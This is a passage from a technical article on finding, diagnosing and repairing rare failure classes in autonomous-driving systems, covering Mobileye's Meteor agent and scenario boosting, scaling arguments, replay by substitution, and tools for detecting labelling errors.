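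Keyword search had low precision because nuScenes tags whole 20-second scenes, so a "construction" tag also covers frames with no visible construction. CLIP captures the general look of an image and often missed hazards such as a lane diversion marked by distant cones. Most of the gain came from adding one vision-language model and the detector. The other models doubled the time and increased recall only slightly, by a few tags on a test this size.

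The recall estimate of 0.966 is probably too high. Annotators prepared the correct answers by correcting forms that the system had already filled in, so they could easily have overlooked hazards that the system had missed too. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the breakdown by category, where recall was 0.97 for bad weather, 0.95 for construction, 0.89 for pedestrians and cyclists at risk, and 0.75 for debris. A pooled recall of 0.966 would require almost every case to involve weather, unless categories missing from the breakdown had much higher recall.

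Precision will also be lower in ordinary driving than on frames chosen for their hazards. Suppose a system finds 96.6% of construction scenes and wrongly tags 5% of other scenes as construction. In the test set, where 29 of 108 frames show construction, 88% of its construction tags would be right, but only 16% would be right in an archive where one frame in 100 shows construction.

Guillen-Perez estimates the cost at $0.85 per 1,000 frames, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The $0.85 covers electricity but not the graphics card or labour. At a minute per frame, one card needs almost 17 hours for 1,000 frames and nearly two years for a million, so a developer would run a faster search first and use the slow system only on the results.

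In one of the errors, a vision-language model correctly recognised a person in a wheelchair, but the fixed list of tags had no such tag, so the system recorded a cyclist. If engineers later counted failures by tag, wheelchair users would never appear as a class. Any fixed list of tags carries this risk. Adding an "other" tag with a free-text description would avoid it, as long as someone reads the descriptions.

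### How Mobileye's Meteor tests a hypothesis

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, combines explanation, search and testing in a software agent called Meteor, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described in *Driving The Long Tail* (May 2026). Meteor uses an index of millions of hours of driving, with embeddings for clips, frames and single objects. A vision-language model adds a description of about 120 words to each clip, along with scores for properties such as visibility and rarity, and categories such as weather and road type.

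Meteor starts from a failure of the current model and proposes a cause. In one example from the post, the hypothesised cause is that a pedestrian detector relies on a head, torso and legs appearing together, so it scores partly hidden people too low. Meteor then writes several searches that should find more such cases, including "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person". It runs them, re-ranks the results and selects the most informative ones.

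Meteor then tests reproducibility by running the model on the selected examples. If the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and passes the examples on for training. If the archive holds too few examples, a generative model produces more. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a simulator called Genario that recreates a failure and varies the weather, lighting and position of obstacles.

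The test is useful because it rejects one-off failures, but comparing a class with the average is a weak check. Partly hidden pedestrians are harder for any model to detect, so an above-average loss does not prove that this model has the hypothesised weakness. The selection step could also bias the result if "informative" examples tend to have high loss. On generated scenes, the model may fail because the images are flawed.

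### Average loss and worst-scenario loss

Meteor is part of a training method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call scenario boosting. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all the data. Scenario boosting instead aims for

min over θ of [ max over s of E(loss of θ on examples of scenario s) ]

where s is a scenario that can be named in words, and E is the average over many variations of it. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average loss, training reduces that loss, and the process repeats with whichever scenario is now the worst.

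Training to minimise average loss does little to fix a rare failure, because even a complete repair barely changes the average. For example, a model might make errors in 1% of ordinary scenes and in every scene with a fallen motorcyclist. The worst-scenario objective depends on the 100% error rate for fallen motorcyclists, however rare they are, so training concentrates on them until another scenario has the highest error rate.

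Boosting, an older technique, increases the weight of individual examples that a model gets wrong, so a single mislabelled image can dominate training. Averaging within a scenario reduces this risk, because one bad label among 200 examples changes the average very little. However, the method can only find scenarios that the agent can name. A failure that depends on a particular combination of sun angle and dirt on the lens may recur often without the agent thinking to describe it. Training could also focus heavily on a scenario in which no system could do well, such as an obstacle that no sensor can detect in time.

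Neither of Mobileye's posts reports a measured reduction in failures, nor does later company news. In Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive Shashua told investors that the robotaxi's performance indicators looked very good, but he did not connect them to Meteor. Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026) reported in October that he still considered performance without a driver a critical milestone yet to be reached.

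### The scaling argument behind scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that collecting more of the same data can't make driving safe enough. If loss is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of examples, then cutting the loss by a factor of r takes r^(1/α) times as much data. With α = 0.1, reducing the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent is doubtful. They attribute exponents below 0.1 to the Chinchilla law, which comes from a 2022 study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues. The best-known fit in that study had exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), reported values below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.28, the same improvement takes about 10¹⁴ times as much data, which is still impossible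 to collect.

A better network might not change the exponent either. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. It found that better models had lower error, but that their error did not fall faster with more data. None of these studies measured driving failures, so the exponent for driving remains unknown.

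A companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), derives a small exponent from a simple network. Nine in ten of its training examples are common and have two equally correct answers, one of which is shown at random. The rest are rare, each with a fixed answer and its own probability p. After T training steps, a rare example has moved the relevant weight in the right direction by an amount proportional to pT, while the common examples have moved it randomly by about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The network learns the rare example only once pT exceeds √(T/d), which requires T to be at least about 1/(d × p²). An example ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many steps.

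Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive a scaling law from this by assuming that the i-th most common rare example has a probability proportional to i^(−β). The error then falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), which is T^(−0.1) for β = 1.25 and T^(−0.25) for β = 2. They did not measure β on driving data.

The random movement is also an assumption. In the trained network that the post constructs, every common example switches off the neurons for rare examples, and switched-off neurons receive no update, so the noise could affect them only earlier in training. Without the noise, the network needs only about 1/p steps to encounter a rare example, and the exponent doubles to (β−1)/β, or 0.2 for β = 1.25. *How rare events shape the learning curves of hierarchical data* (Kang, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) derives a law of the same form for an artificial classification task.

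The figure of 10⁴⁰ is therefore unreliable, but under every plausible exponent, removing rare failures just by collecting more ordinary driving data is infeasible. In the simple network, raising a scenario's share of the training data from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the required steps by a factor of a million. This supports any method that concentrates rare cases, including the triggers on a vehicle, not just Meteor.

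### False classes and misleading names

An agent that proposes and tests hypotheses automatically will accept some false ones. Suppose a detector misses 2% of all pedestrians, and the agent accepts a hypothesis if the detector misses at least five in a sample of 100 relevant clips. If the condition in the hypothesis makes no difference, the detector will miss two on average, but it will miss five or more by chance about 5% of the time. An agent that tests 200 hypotheses whose conditions make no difference will therefore add about ten false classes to the list.

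If the agent also tests 20 real classes, each with a miss rate of 10%, it will accept nearly all of them. The list then has about 30 entries, a third of them false. Each false class takes up engineers' time and may lead them to change a model for no reason. Repeating the test on 100 clips not used in the first test leaves, on average, half a false class and 19 real ones. A stricter threshold in the first test would also remove false classes, but it would reject more real ones.

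A class can pass both tests and still have a misleading name. Suppose a detector misses 12% of pedestrians at night and 1% by day, whatever they wear. Suppose also that 80% of the clips of people in draped clothing were recorded at night, compared with only 10% of the clips of people in other clothes. The detector then misses 9.8% of the first group and 2.1% of the second. "Pedestrians in draped clothing" therefore looks like a real class, and new clips from the same archive will show the same pattern, even though clothing has no effect.

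Comparing only the night clips exposes the mistake, because the detector misses 12% of both groups. Engineers should make this comparison before they collect data, since extra daytime clips of people in draped clothing would not fix the problem. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models can give plausible but wrong explanations, and suggest checking them in simulation, where engineers can change one condition and hold the rest constant. Even with a correct description such as "pedestrians at night", engineers know only when the system fails and still have to diagnose which part of it is responsible.

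### Ranking the classes

Engineers can rank classes by total harm, which is the number of failures multiplied by their average severity. They can also rank classes by the expected harm each time the situation occurs, which is how scenario boosting picks the worst class. The invented numbers below use a severity scale on which an uncomfortable stop counts as 1 and a probable death as 1,000.

| Failure class | Encounters per 100 million miles | Share that fail | Severity | Total harm | Harm per encounter |
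|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard for a plastic bag | 100,000 | 2% | 1 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Reacts late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van | 500 | 1% | 500 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Enters a street closed for roadworks | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 400 | 0.4 |
| Fails to avoid a fallen motorcyclist | 1 | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The pedestrian class ranks first by total harm, and the plastic bag second. By harm per encounter, the motorcyclist ranks far above the others and the plastic bag last. A team that can repair only one class would prevent the most harm by fixing the pedestrian class. But each year, a fleet driving 200 million miles would meet two fallen motorcyclists and probably hit one or both. A developer who knows about such a failure would find it hard to justify leaving it unfixed just because the situation is rare.

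Total harm depends heavily on the severity scores, which are partly a matter of judgement. If hard braking is scored 2 instead of 1 because it sometimes causes a rear-end crash, the plastic bag moves to the top of the ranking, with a total harm of 4,000. Automatic scoring cannot yet settle how severe a failure is. Semantic-Drive's risk scores differed from human ones by an average of 0.68 on a ten-point scale, but it initially gave only 3 out of 10 to a large dumpster blocking the car's lane.

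The failure counts also depend on the share of failures that the triggers catch. Suppose they catch 80% of the hard braking but only 20% of the late reactions to pedestrians, some of which leave no clear signal. The logs would then contain 1,600 braking failures and one pedestrian failure per 100 million miles. Their total harm would be 1,600 and 500, which would reverse the order of the top two classes. Engineers should therefore divide each count by the estimated catch rate for that class before ranking.

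Ranking by the worst class does not require knowing how common a situation is, but the result depends on how finely engineers divide the classes. They could split off "pedestrians in dark clothing stepping out from behind a white van in rain" and find that the system failed in the only two examples. The class would have a failure rate of 100% and rise in the ranking. Requiring a minimum number of independent examples prevents this, but it also delays action on rare classes in which the system really does fail often.

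A developer can combine the two rankings by working through the list in order of total harm while also setting a maximum failure rate for any class that could kill someone. With a limit of 10%, the team would have to act on the fallen motorcyclist class immediately and could then turn to the pedestrian class. If no repair is ready, the team could restrict where or when the cars drive.

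## Diagnosing the cause of a failure class

In the ranking example, the failure class with the most total harm was late reactions to pedestrians who step out from behind vans. The cause could be a misaligned camera, too few training clips, or a planner that brakes too gently.

### Seven causes and their tests

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or calibration fault | Compare failure rates between cars; project lidar points onto the camera image | A few cars account for most failures, or the points miss the objects' outlines |
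| Wrong or ambiguous label | Have two people relabel similar training examples without seeing the old labels | They agree with each other but not with the old label (wrong), or disagree with each other (ambiguous) |
| Too few training examples | Train on a quarter, half and all of the class's examples, and test each version on the held-out failure set | The error rate is still falling when the examples run out |
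| A model that cannot represent the distinction | Train heavily on the class and test on those same examples | The error rate stays high even on examples used in training |
| Wrong prediction of another road user | Replay the event with correct objects, then add the paths that road users really took | The failure persists with correct objects and disappears with correct paths |
| A planning rule or cost that prefers the wrong action | Replay the event with correct objects and paths, then inspect the candidate plans and their scores | The failure persists although reviewers agree on the right action |
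| Unclear requirement | Ask several qualified reviewers what the car should have done under the written requirement | The reviewers disagree |

The order in which causes are tested matters because an earlier cause can distort the test for a later one. For instance, wrong labels can make it look as if extra training examples don't help.

Small sensor faults can have large effects. If a camera points half a degree away from its assumed direction, an object 50 metres away appears 0.44 metres to one side. This can make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane, or vice versa.

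Engineers can test for a shortage of examples by training the model on increasing numbers of clips and comparing its error rates on held-out data. Suppose a detector misses 40% of the held-out pedestrians after training on 250 clips of the class, 30% after 500 and 22% after 1,000. More clips will probably help. If the rates are instead 40%, 31% and 30%, another thousand similar clips would probably achieve little, and engineers should check whether the model can represent the distinction at all.

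A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 150 metres away is only about 11 pixels high in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the network's early layers compress each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one set of numbers, they may discard detail that later layers need. Engineers can check for that detail by training a small classifier on an intermediate layer, as Tesla did for its tyre trigger. If the classifier works on new examples, the detail is present and engineers can look for the fault in the later layers. A low error rate on the training clips is weaker evidence, because a large network can memorise a thousand clips without learning anything general.

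Requirements are often unclear because perception tasks use human categories. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that nobody can fully specify "pedestrian" by rules, and that a training set can't replace a specification because it covers only a limited number of cases. They estimate that about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, no longer apply when a component has no specification. Requirements come last in the table because the other tests have to rule out a malfunction first. It is still worth checking quickly at the start whether two reviewers agree that the event was a failure, since otherwise there is nothing to diagnose.

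### Replay by substitution

The tests for prediction and planning rely on replay by substitution. Engineers rerun a recorded event through the software, but replace one part's output with the correct answer and let the later parts respond. If the failure disappears, it probably would not have happened without the error in that output. People or large offline models label the correct objects in the recording. The correct predictions are the paths that the road users then took.

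Suppose a developer has 100 recordings in which the car braked too late for a pedestrian. Engineers first replay each one unchanged. In six of them the car now brakes in time, perhaps because the original failure depended on a processing delay that the replay didn't reproduce. They replay each of the other 94 three more times, once with correct objects, once with correct predictions for the objects the car detected, and once with both.

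| When the failure disappears | Events | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| With correct objects, but not with correct predictions alone | 38 | Repair perception |
| With correct predictions, but not with correct objects alone | 14 | Repair prediction |
| With either correction alone | 9 | Either repair is enough |
| Only with both corrections together | 13 | Repair both |
| Never | 20 | Examine planning, vehicle control and the requirement |

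In one of the 13 joint cases, the perception model might place a pedestrian half a metre too far from the road while the prediction model forecasts that she will stand still. Correcting only one of these errors doesn't help. If only her position is corrected, the predicted path still keeps her on the pavement, and if only her movement is corrected, the path starts too far from the road and stops just short of the car's lane.

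If engineers corrected the objects first and then added the predictions, 47 failures would disappear at the first step and another 27 at the second. A better prediction model alone could fix 23 events. These are 14 of the 27, plus nine that disappeared at the first step but would have responded to either repair. The other 13 of the 27 also need better perception. Running each correction separately as well as together keeps engineers from assuming that better prediction alone could fix all 27.

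In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used an early form of the method on image-captioning software. One component detected words that fitted the image, another wrote possible captions and a third ranked them. People corrected each component's output for 1,000 images, and other people judged the resulting captions. The share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0% with corrected words alone, 59.3% with corrected caption writing alone, 73.6% with corrected ranking alone and 86.9% with all three. The system's designers had expected the word detector to matter more than the ranking.

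Some corrections made the captions worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing that word led the caption writer to produce a sentence about a person, because its language statistics gave a bear in glasses a low probability. A driving system may likewise depend on one error to offset another, so engineers should also run substitutions on events the car handled well.

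Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, tested substitution on a simulated driving system with separate modules. They searched for collisions in which only one module had made errors in the last half-second, then reran each collision with that module's output corrected. This prevented 89% of the collisions attributed to perception, 89% of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control. For planning and control, however, the "correct" output was to brake immediately, which might prevent a collision whatever its cause.

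Selecting collisions with errors in only one module also made the task easier than it would be in practice. When Wang and colleagues ran two existing collision-search tools on the same system, 237 of the 363 collisions did not trace to a single module, typically because several modules had errors.

An error in the log may also be unrelated to the failure. Wang and colleagues added random errors of up to half a metre to the predicted paths in 100 simulated drives that had gone well, and only 17% then failed. With errors of up to a metre, 45% failed. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) also found perception errors that looked harmless on common accuracy measures but still made the planner fail. Engineers therefore can't find the cause just by looking for the component with the worst score.

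The corrected data must not include information that was unavailable to the car at the time. If the labels include a pedestrian while she is still hidden behind a van, the car brakes early in the replay, and engineers wrongly conclude that the perception system failed to detect her. Supplying her actual path has a similar problem, because no model could have predicted with certainty that she would step out. A fairer test supplies a plausible forecast, such as a 20% chance that she will cross.

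The recording also becomes less realistic once the replayed car departs from what it originally did, since a driver behind it would have reacted. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses a fixed recording for only about a second after the change, because drivers take about that long to respond. Longer replays need closed-loop simulation.

### Why end-to-end models are harder to diagnose

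An end-to-end network may have no object list or predicted paths for engineers to correct. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) limited their review, *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, to modular systems, partly because many debugging techniques assume access to separate modules. They point out that even in a modular system, each module may run thousands of times in one drive, and its outputs affect what the sensors see next. An early mistake can therefore be hard to tell from its consequences.

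Engineers can still change the scene instead of the network's internal data. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one at a time in simulation and measures how the driving changes. It uses these changes as a reference for judging attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. The weights seem to explain the network's decisions, but they may not. The planner received a list of objects, so removing one was easy. Erasing a pedestrian from camera footage is harder, and the editing itself could change the network's behaviour.

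*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) starts from an empty road instead, adds the correct data for one object at a time and measures the change in the planned path. This misses failures that depend on two objects together, such as a van hiding a pedestrian. Removing objects one at a time misses cases where either of two objects alone would have made the car stop.

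Developers can restore some of the missing boundaries by training the network to produce intermediate outputs, such as objects, predicted paths, candidate plans and scores. If the object output omits a pedestrian who was in the scene, engineers can check object detection first. If the output includes her, the part that chose the action still may not have used that information. Engineers can substitute a corrected output only if later parts of the network use it as an input, so they should first confirm that editing it changes the plan.

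Xiaomi's driving network, described in *DriveFoundry*, has five tasks whose outputs can help diagnose a failure: perceiving the scene, identifying the factors that matter for the decision, proposing plans, predicting what the camera would see after each plan, and rating the plans. On its fastest route, the network only proposes and rates plans, so there is no perception output to inspect. Rerunning the event with all five tasks would produce one, but might also change the decision.

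### Missing, misranked and infeasible plans

The 20 events that remained after both corrections in the worked example require a closer look at planning. *DriveFoundry* uses two gaps to distinguish a good plan that the planner never generated from one that it generated but ranked too low. Suppose stopping scores 10 points but the planner never generated that plan, its best candidate scores 7, and the car chose one that scores 2. The missing candidate then accounts for 3 of the 8 lost points, and the ranking accounts for the other 5.

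This calculation covers only plans that satisfy the hard driving constraints. *DriveFoundry* rejects infeasible plans with a separate rule-based check, which can also be wrong. The table below uses invented counts, but its responses follow the paper.

| Finding | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No good candidate | 7 | Add the missing decisions or paths as training targets |
| A good candidate ranked too low | 9 | Review the predicted consequences and the ratings of plans |
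| A wrong feasibility judgement | 3 | Review the scene facts, their links to decisions, and the checking rules |

In the one remaining event, the reviewers disagree about what the car should have done, so the requirement needs work before the planner does.

The true value of a plan is difficult to obtain because it depends on everything that would have followed. Xiaomi approximates it with rules and learned ratings. If a rating is wrong, a good plan can look poor, and engineers may try to add it when it was already among the candidates. Human reviewers therefore decide which parts of the record to correct.

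*DriveFoundry* also defines the value of a correction, which it calls the expected learning gain:

G(e, ℓ) = E[ J(θ⁺) − J(θ) ]

Here e is a recorded event, ℓ is a new or revised annotation, θ is the model before training on it and θ⁺ is the model afterwards. J is the expected total reward for driving in closed loop, and the network design and its settings stay the same. Calculating the gain would take a separate training run for every possible annotation. The engineers instead set priorities by severity, coverage of different scenes, disagreement between models and annotation cost, and measure the gain later in closed-loop tests.

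The paper reports no measured learning gains and no test of how often its diagnoses were correct. Its most relevant experiment covers two failure classes: changing lanes early for roadworks and driving around a stationary vehicle. Two versions of the model each trained on 20,000 new samples, half of them similar-looking scenes that called for a different decision. On 200 test clips per class, the version that also learned which factors justified each decision passed 84.5% of the roadworks clips and 73.5% of the stationary-vehicle clips. The other version passed 60.5% and 45.5%, respectively.

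Those gaps are too large to be chance. The weaker version often confused a roadside barrier with roadworks blocking the lane, or a traffic queue with a broken-down car, so learning the reasons seems to help distinguish situations that look alike. But the paper gives no pass rates from before the extra training, and the experiment did not compare a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

The other experiments measure the model more than the diagnosis. Adding the other four tasks to the planning task one by one cut the collision rate on 2,574 test examples from 17.05% to 11.40%. The largest drop, from 16.07% to 13.17%, came from adding the task that rates plans. This suggests that the model was weak at ranking plans, although adding the tasks in a different order might have divided the improvement differently.

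Comparing two accuracy measures also gives a rough idea of how much error comes from missing plans and how much from misranked ones. On a set of difficult clips, the closest of the larger Xiaomi model's six candidates was on average 0.43 metres from the human driver's path over five seconds, while the candidate it chose was 0.83 metres away. Better ranking could therefore have removed up to half of the error. However, distance from the human's path is an imperfect guide to safety, because another path may be just as safe.

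In 1,607 closed-loop simulations, the larger Xiaomi model had close encounters in 19.1% of scenarios, compared with 21.9% for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, which has nearly four times as many parameters. Their at-fault rates were 5.4% and 5.7%, a difference of about five scenarios, and the Xiaomi model made slightly less progress along its routes. A smaller Xiaomi model that chose its tasks case by case used 28% as many computation tokens as full reasoning and had almost the same close-encounter rate (23.7% versus 23.5%). In road tests, the system ran ten times a second, but the paper reports no safety results from them.

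The model's explanations are useful leads but not reliable diagnoses. Human reviewers accepted 84.2% of them in 298 selected cases. The model identified the key factors with 75.2% accuracy on 1,000 annotated frames, so an engineer who trusted it without checking would often start from the wrong factor.

### How practitioners diagnose failures

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners and asked them to investigate a hypothetical computer-vision model before its release. The software-engineering literature describes debugging in four steps: gather context and form a hypothesis, prepare a test, run it, and revise the hypothesis or apply a repair. The practitioners' procedures varied widely, and they often needed help from colleagues. They overlooked some kinds of problem, such as faulty dataset contents and brittleness, and most didn't know the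 research on debugging machine-learning models. The study did not examine driving fleets, where engineers also have to trace failures between components.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) tested language models on that task, using a team of software agents to investigate 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each agent used a different method, such as working backwards from the failure through a tree of possible causes. In 10 of the 12 incidents, the team's top three hypotheses included a file that the real repair had changed. A single agent using the same model achieved this in eight, a difference that could be due to chance.

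A plausible theory can mislead a diagnosis. In one case, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop. The truck searched for undrivable ground only below a set speed, and it had briefly exceeded that speed, so it did not detect the edge. The person who reported the problem had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed this theory. In the team, an agent that had the speed observation but not the theory found the real cause.

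Ignoring such theories altogether would also be a mistake, because in another incident only the agent assigned to check the reporter's theory produced the correct explanation. Seegers and colleagues therefore gave all the agents the plain observations but only one of them the theory. A human team could divide the work the same way.

Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. In three incidents, the agents named a file or module that the repair had changed but explained the failure incorrectly. Two engineers who knew the real repairs disagreed about what counts as a correct diagnosis. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, and the other did so in four.

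### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis usually shows up after the repair, when the new version handles the collected clips but still fails on new examples of the class. For example, engineers might repair a model using 100 failed clips, then test it on 1,000 new encounters with the same situation, recorded on other days and in other places.

| Version | Collected clips that fail (of 100) | Fresh encounters that fail (of 1,000) |
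|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 100 |
| Retrained without the new data | 75 | 99 |
| Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | 5 | 92 |
| Repaired after a correct diagnosis | 5 | 20 |

Testing on the collected clips can't distinguish the two repairs, because a network can memorize the particular streets and people in 100 clips. It also exaggerates any improvement, because all the clips failed under the old version and some borderline ones will pass after almost any change to the model, even retraining without new data. On the fresh encounters, the fall from 100 failures to 92 could easily be chance, unlike the fall to 20.

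A poor result on fresh encounters can also mean that the diagnosis was right but the clips were too similar, for example because most came from one street. Engineers can add clips from other places and test again on unused encounters. If the failure rate drops, the training data was too narrow. If it barely changes, they should return to the list of causes.

Another warning sign is that a component improves but the driving doesn't. A detector might find 96% of pedestrians instead of 90%, yet the car brakes late as often as before. The detector may have had nothing to do with the late braking, or the events may resemble the 13 in the worked example that needed two corrections. Repeating the substitutions with the new detector distinguishes the two. If correct predictions alone now remove failures that previously needed both corrections, the detector repair was useful and prediction is the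 next part to fix.

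## Correcting labels and gathering more examples

If the diagnosis points to wrong labels or too few examples, engineers repair the training data before they retrain the model. They correct the labels first, because retraining on wrong labels teaches the model the same failure again. In the van example, suppose labellers drew a box around each pedestrian only after her legs came into view. Every earlier frame then trains the detector to treat a head above a bonnet as background, and adding a thousand new clips labelled the same way would make the problem worse.

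Labelling errors often start in the instructions. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners about labelling for driving perception. One said that labellers differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. Some instructions were also unclear about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One data scientist estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets had cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. When labellers disagree, engineers should clarify the instruction before ordering new labels, or the new labels will vary just as much.

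### Finding wrong labels

Rechecking every label by hand costs too much, so engineers use software to pick out the suspicious ones. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, an early tool built to find objects that labellers had missed entirely. Fixy replaces some of the hand-written consistency rules described earlier with patterns learned from existing labels.

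Fixy runs a lidar detector over a labelled scene and joins overlapping boxes from successive frames into tracks, each of which should follow one object. From existing labels, it learns which sizes and speeds are common for each type of object. It then excludes every track that includes a human label and ranks the rest from most to least normal. A remaining track with the size and speed of a truck is probably a real truck with a missing label. If the box keeps changing size, the detector probably made a mistake. To look for detector errors instead, engineers reverse the ranking so that the least normal tracks come first.

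The score is the average logarithm of the likelihoods, which keeps long and short tracks comparable. For example, if a truck's measured volumes in two frames have likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 and its speed has a likelihood of 0.21, the score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

In one 15-second scene that experts had audited in full, Fixy's top ten candidates for each type of object included 18 of the 24 missing objects. One error it found was a motorcycle close to the car but visible for less than a second, which both the labelling company and an internal audit had missed. In Lyft's public driving dataset, Kang and colleagues found missing objects in 32 of 46 scenes. In those scenes, 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real errors, compared with 32% for a hand-written rule with its alarms in random order and 39% with the detector's most confident predictions first. These percentages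 exclude scenes with no known errors, where every candidate would be a false alarm, so reviewers working through the whole dataset would see a lower percentage. Fixy's lead was smaller on the internal data, where 76% of its top candidates were real errors, compared with 71% for the better version of the rule.

Fixy can't find an object that both the labeller and the detector missed. Its ranking also works against rare objects with unusual sizes and shapes. If a labeller misses a truck covered in branches, for example, Fixy may place it far down the list. Engineers repairing a rare class should therefore check its labels directly instead of relying on a general ranking.

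*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar et al., 2025), a study from Mercedes-Benz, uses two models to find labeling errors. A detector flags possible errors where its predictions conflict with the labels, for instance because the class differs or the two boxes overlap too little. A vision-language model then checks a crop of the image with the box drawn on it to judge whether the box contains the named object and fits it well.

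Vasa and colleagues planted errors in two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuImages, by shifting boxes, swapping classes, deleting labels and adding false ones. They tested Llama, an open vision-language model from Meta, before and after training it on examples of such errors with written explanations.

| Dataset and share of labels with planted errors | Method | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
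|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, about 30% | Detector alone | 96% | 72% |
| | Detector and untrained Llama | 45% | 89% |
| | Detector and trained Llama | 92% | 94% |
| nuImages, about 15% | Detector alone | 86% | 19% |
| | Detector and untrained Llama | 44% | 30% |
| | Detector and trained Llama | 77% | 78% |

The nuImages test is more realistic because its detector was trained on labels with planted errors. Both tests give the trained Llama an advantage because its training included the same four kinds of error.

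Without such training, the vision-language models were weak at judging box position. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 caught 95% of the swapped classes that reached it but only 59% of the shifted boxes, and DeepSeek-VL2 caught 1% of the shifted boxes. Training raised the share that Llama caught from 14% to 90%. Newer models may need less help, but a team should test this on its own data.

On KITTI's original labels, with no planted errors, the method flagged 71 labels, of which 39 (55%) were real mistakes. That share is well below the 94% in the planted test, mainly because real errors were much rarer. Deleting all 71 would have removed 32 correct labels. Vasa and colleagues note that the correct labels their method removes are often difficult or ambiguous cases, which a team repairing rare failures most needs to keep.

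Vasa and colleagues cleaned the labels of a test set, which brought the detector's measured average precision back up from 22% to 33%, compared with 38% on the original labels. They did not retrain the detector on cleaned data, so the study did not show that cleaning labels produces a better detector.

### Changing a label only after review

*WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sound rule for handling suspicious labels in a general vision system from Tencent, trained on about 100 million images. When the model's output differs from a label, the team reviews the label before deciding whether to change it. If the label is right, the team keeps it and may use the example more often in training. If the label is wrong, the team corrects or regenerates it. Unresolved cases stay out of the training data.

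The review is necessary because, on KITTI, automatic changes would have damaged almost as many labels as they fixed. Automatically changing labels to match a model's predictions would also tend to remove the evidence of its failures. In the van example, the detector misses a correctly labeled pedestrian, and deleting the label would make the failure look solved.

Tencent's team also records where each label came from, which model version exposed an error and what the reviewers decided. If a labelling tool turns out to be faulty, the team can use these records to find and regenerate every label the tool produced. In driving, the unresolved cases may come mostly from the class being repaired, such as people barely visible behind a van. Engineers should count how many cases they leave out of each class, and treat a high count as a sign that the labelling instruction is unclear.

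### Auto-labelling and inherited errors

People can't draw billions of boxes, so large offline models produce most of the labels. In Tencent's pipeline, two detectors propose boxes, a vision-language model checks each box against the requested category, and another model traces the object's outline. People then check a sample. Offline models for driving can also use later frames to label earlier ones. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van after two seconds, the software can track her backwards and label the frames in which only her head was visible. On such frames, automatic labels can be better than those from a person who looks at one image at a time.

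The next model can learn the labeller's errors. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but consistent ones don't. Suppose an offline model labels 700 of every 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians and always misses the other 300, who are pushing bicycles. A new detector trained on these labels learns to ignore people with bicycles. If it finds 95% of the labelled pedestrians and none of the others, it scores 95% on a test set labelled by the same offline model, but finds only 66.5% of all the partly hidden pedestrians.

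A label checker may not flag this, because the new detector's predictions match the labels. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for any error that recurs consistently in the training data. The held-out failure set therefore needs labels that people have made or checked independently. Reviewers must look at whole images, not just the existing boxes, because a missing label has no box.

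*AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) automates most of this work for object detection. The system describes driving images in words and compares each description with the detector's output to find types of object the detector doesn't recognize. It then searches a large pool for similar images, labels them with vision-language models and retrains the detector. To check the retrained detector, a language model describes varied scenes containing the new object, and people review the detector's predictions on matching images.

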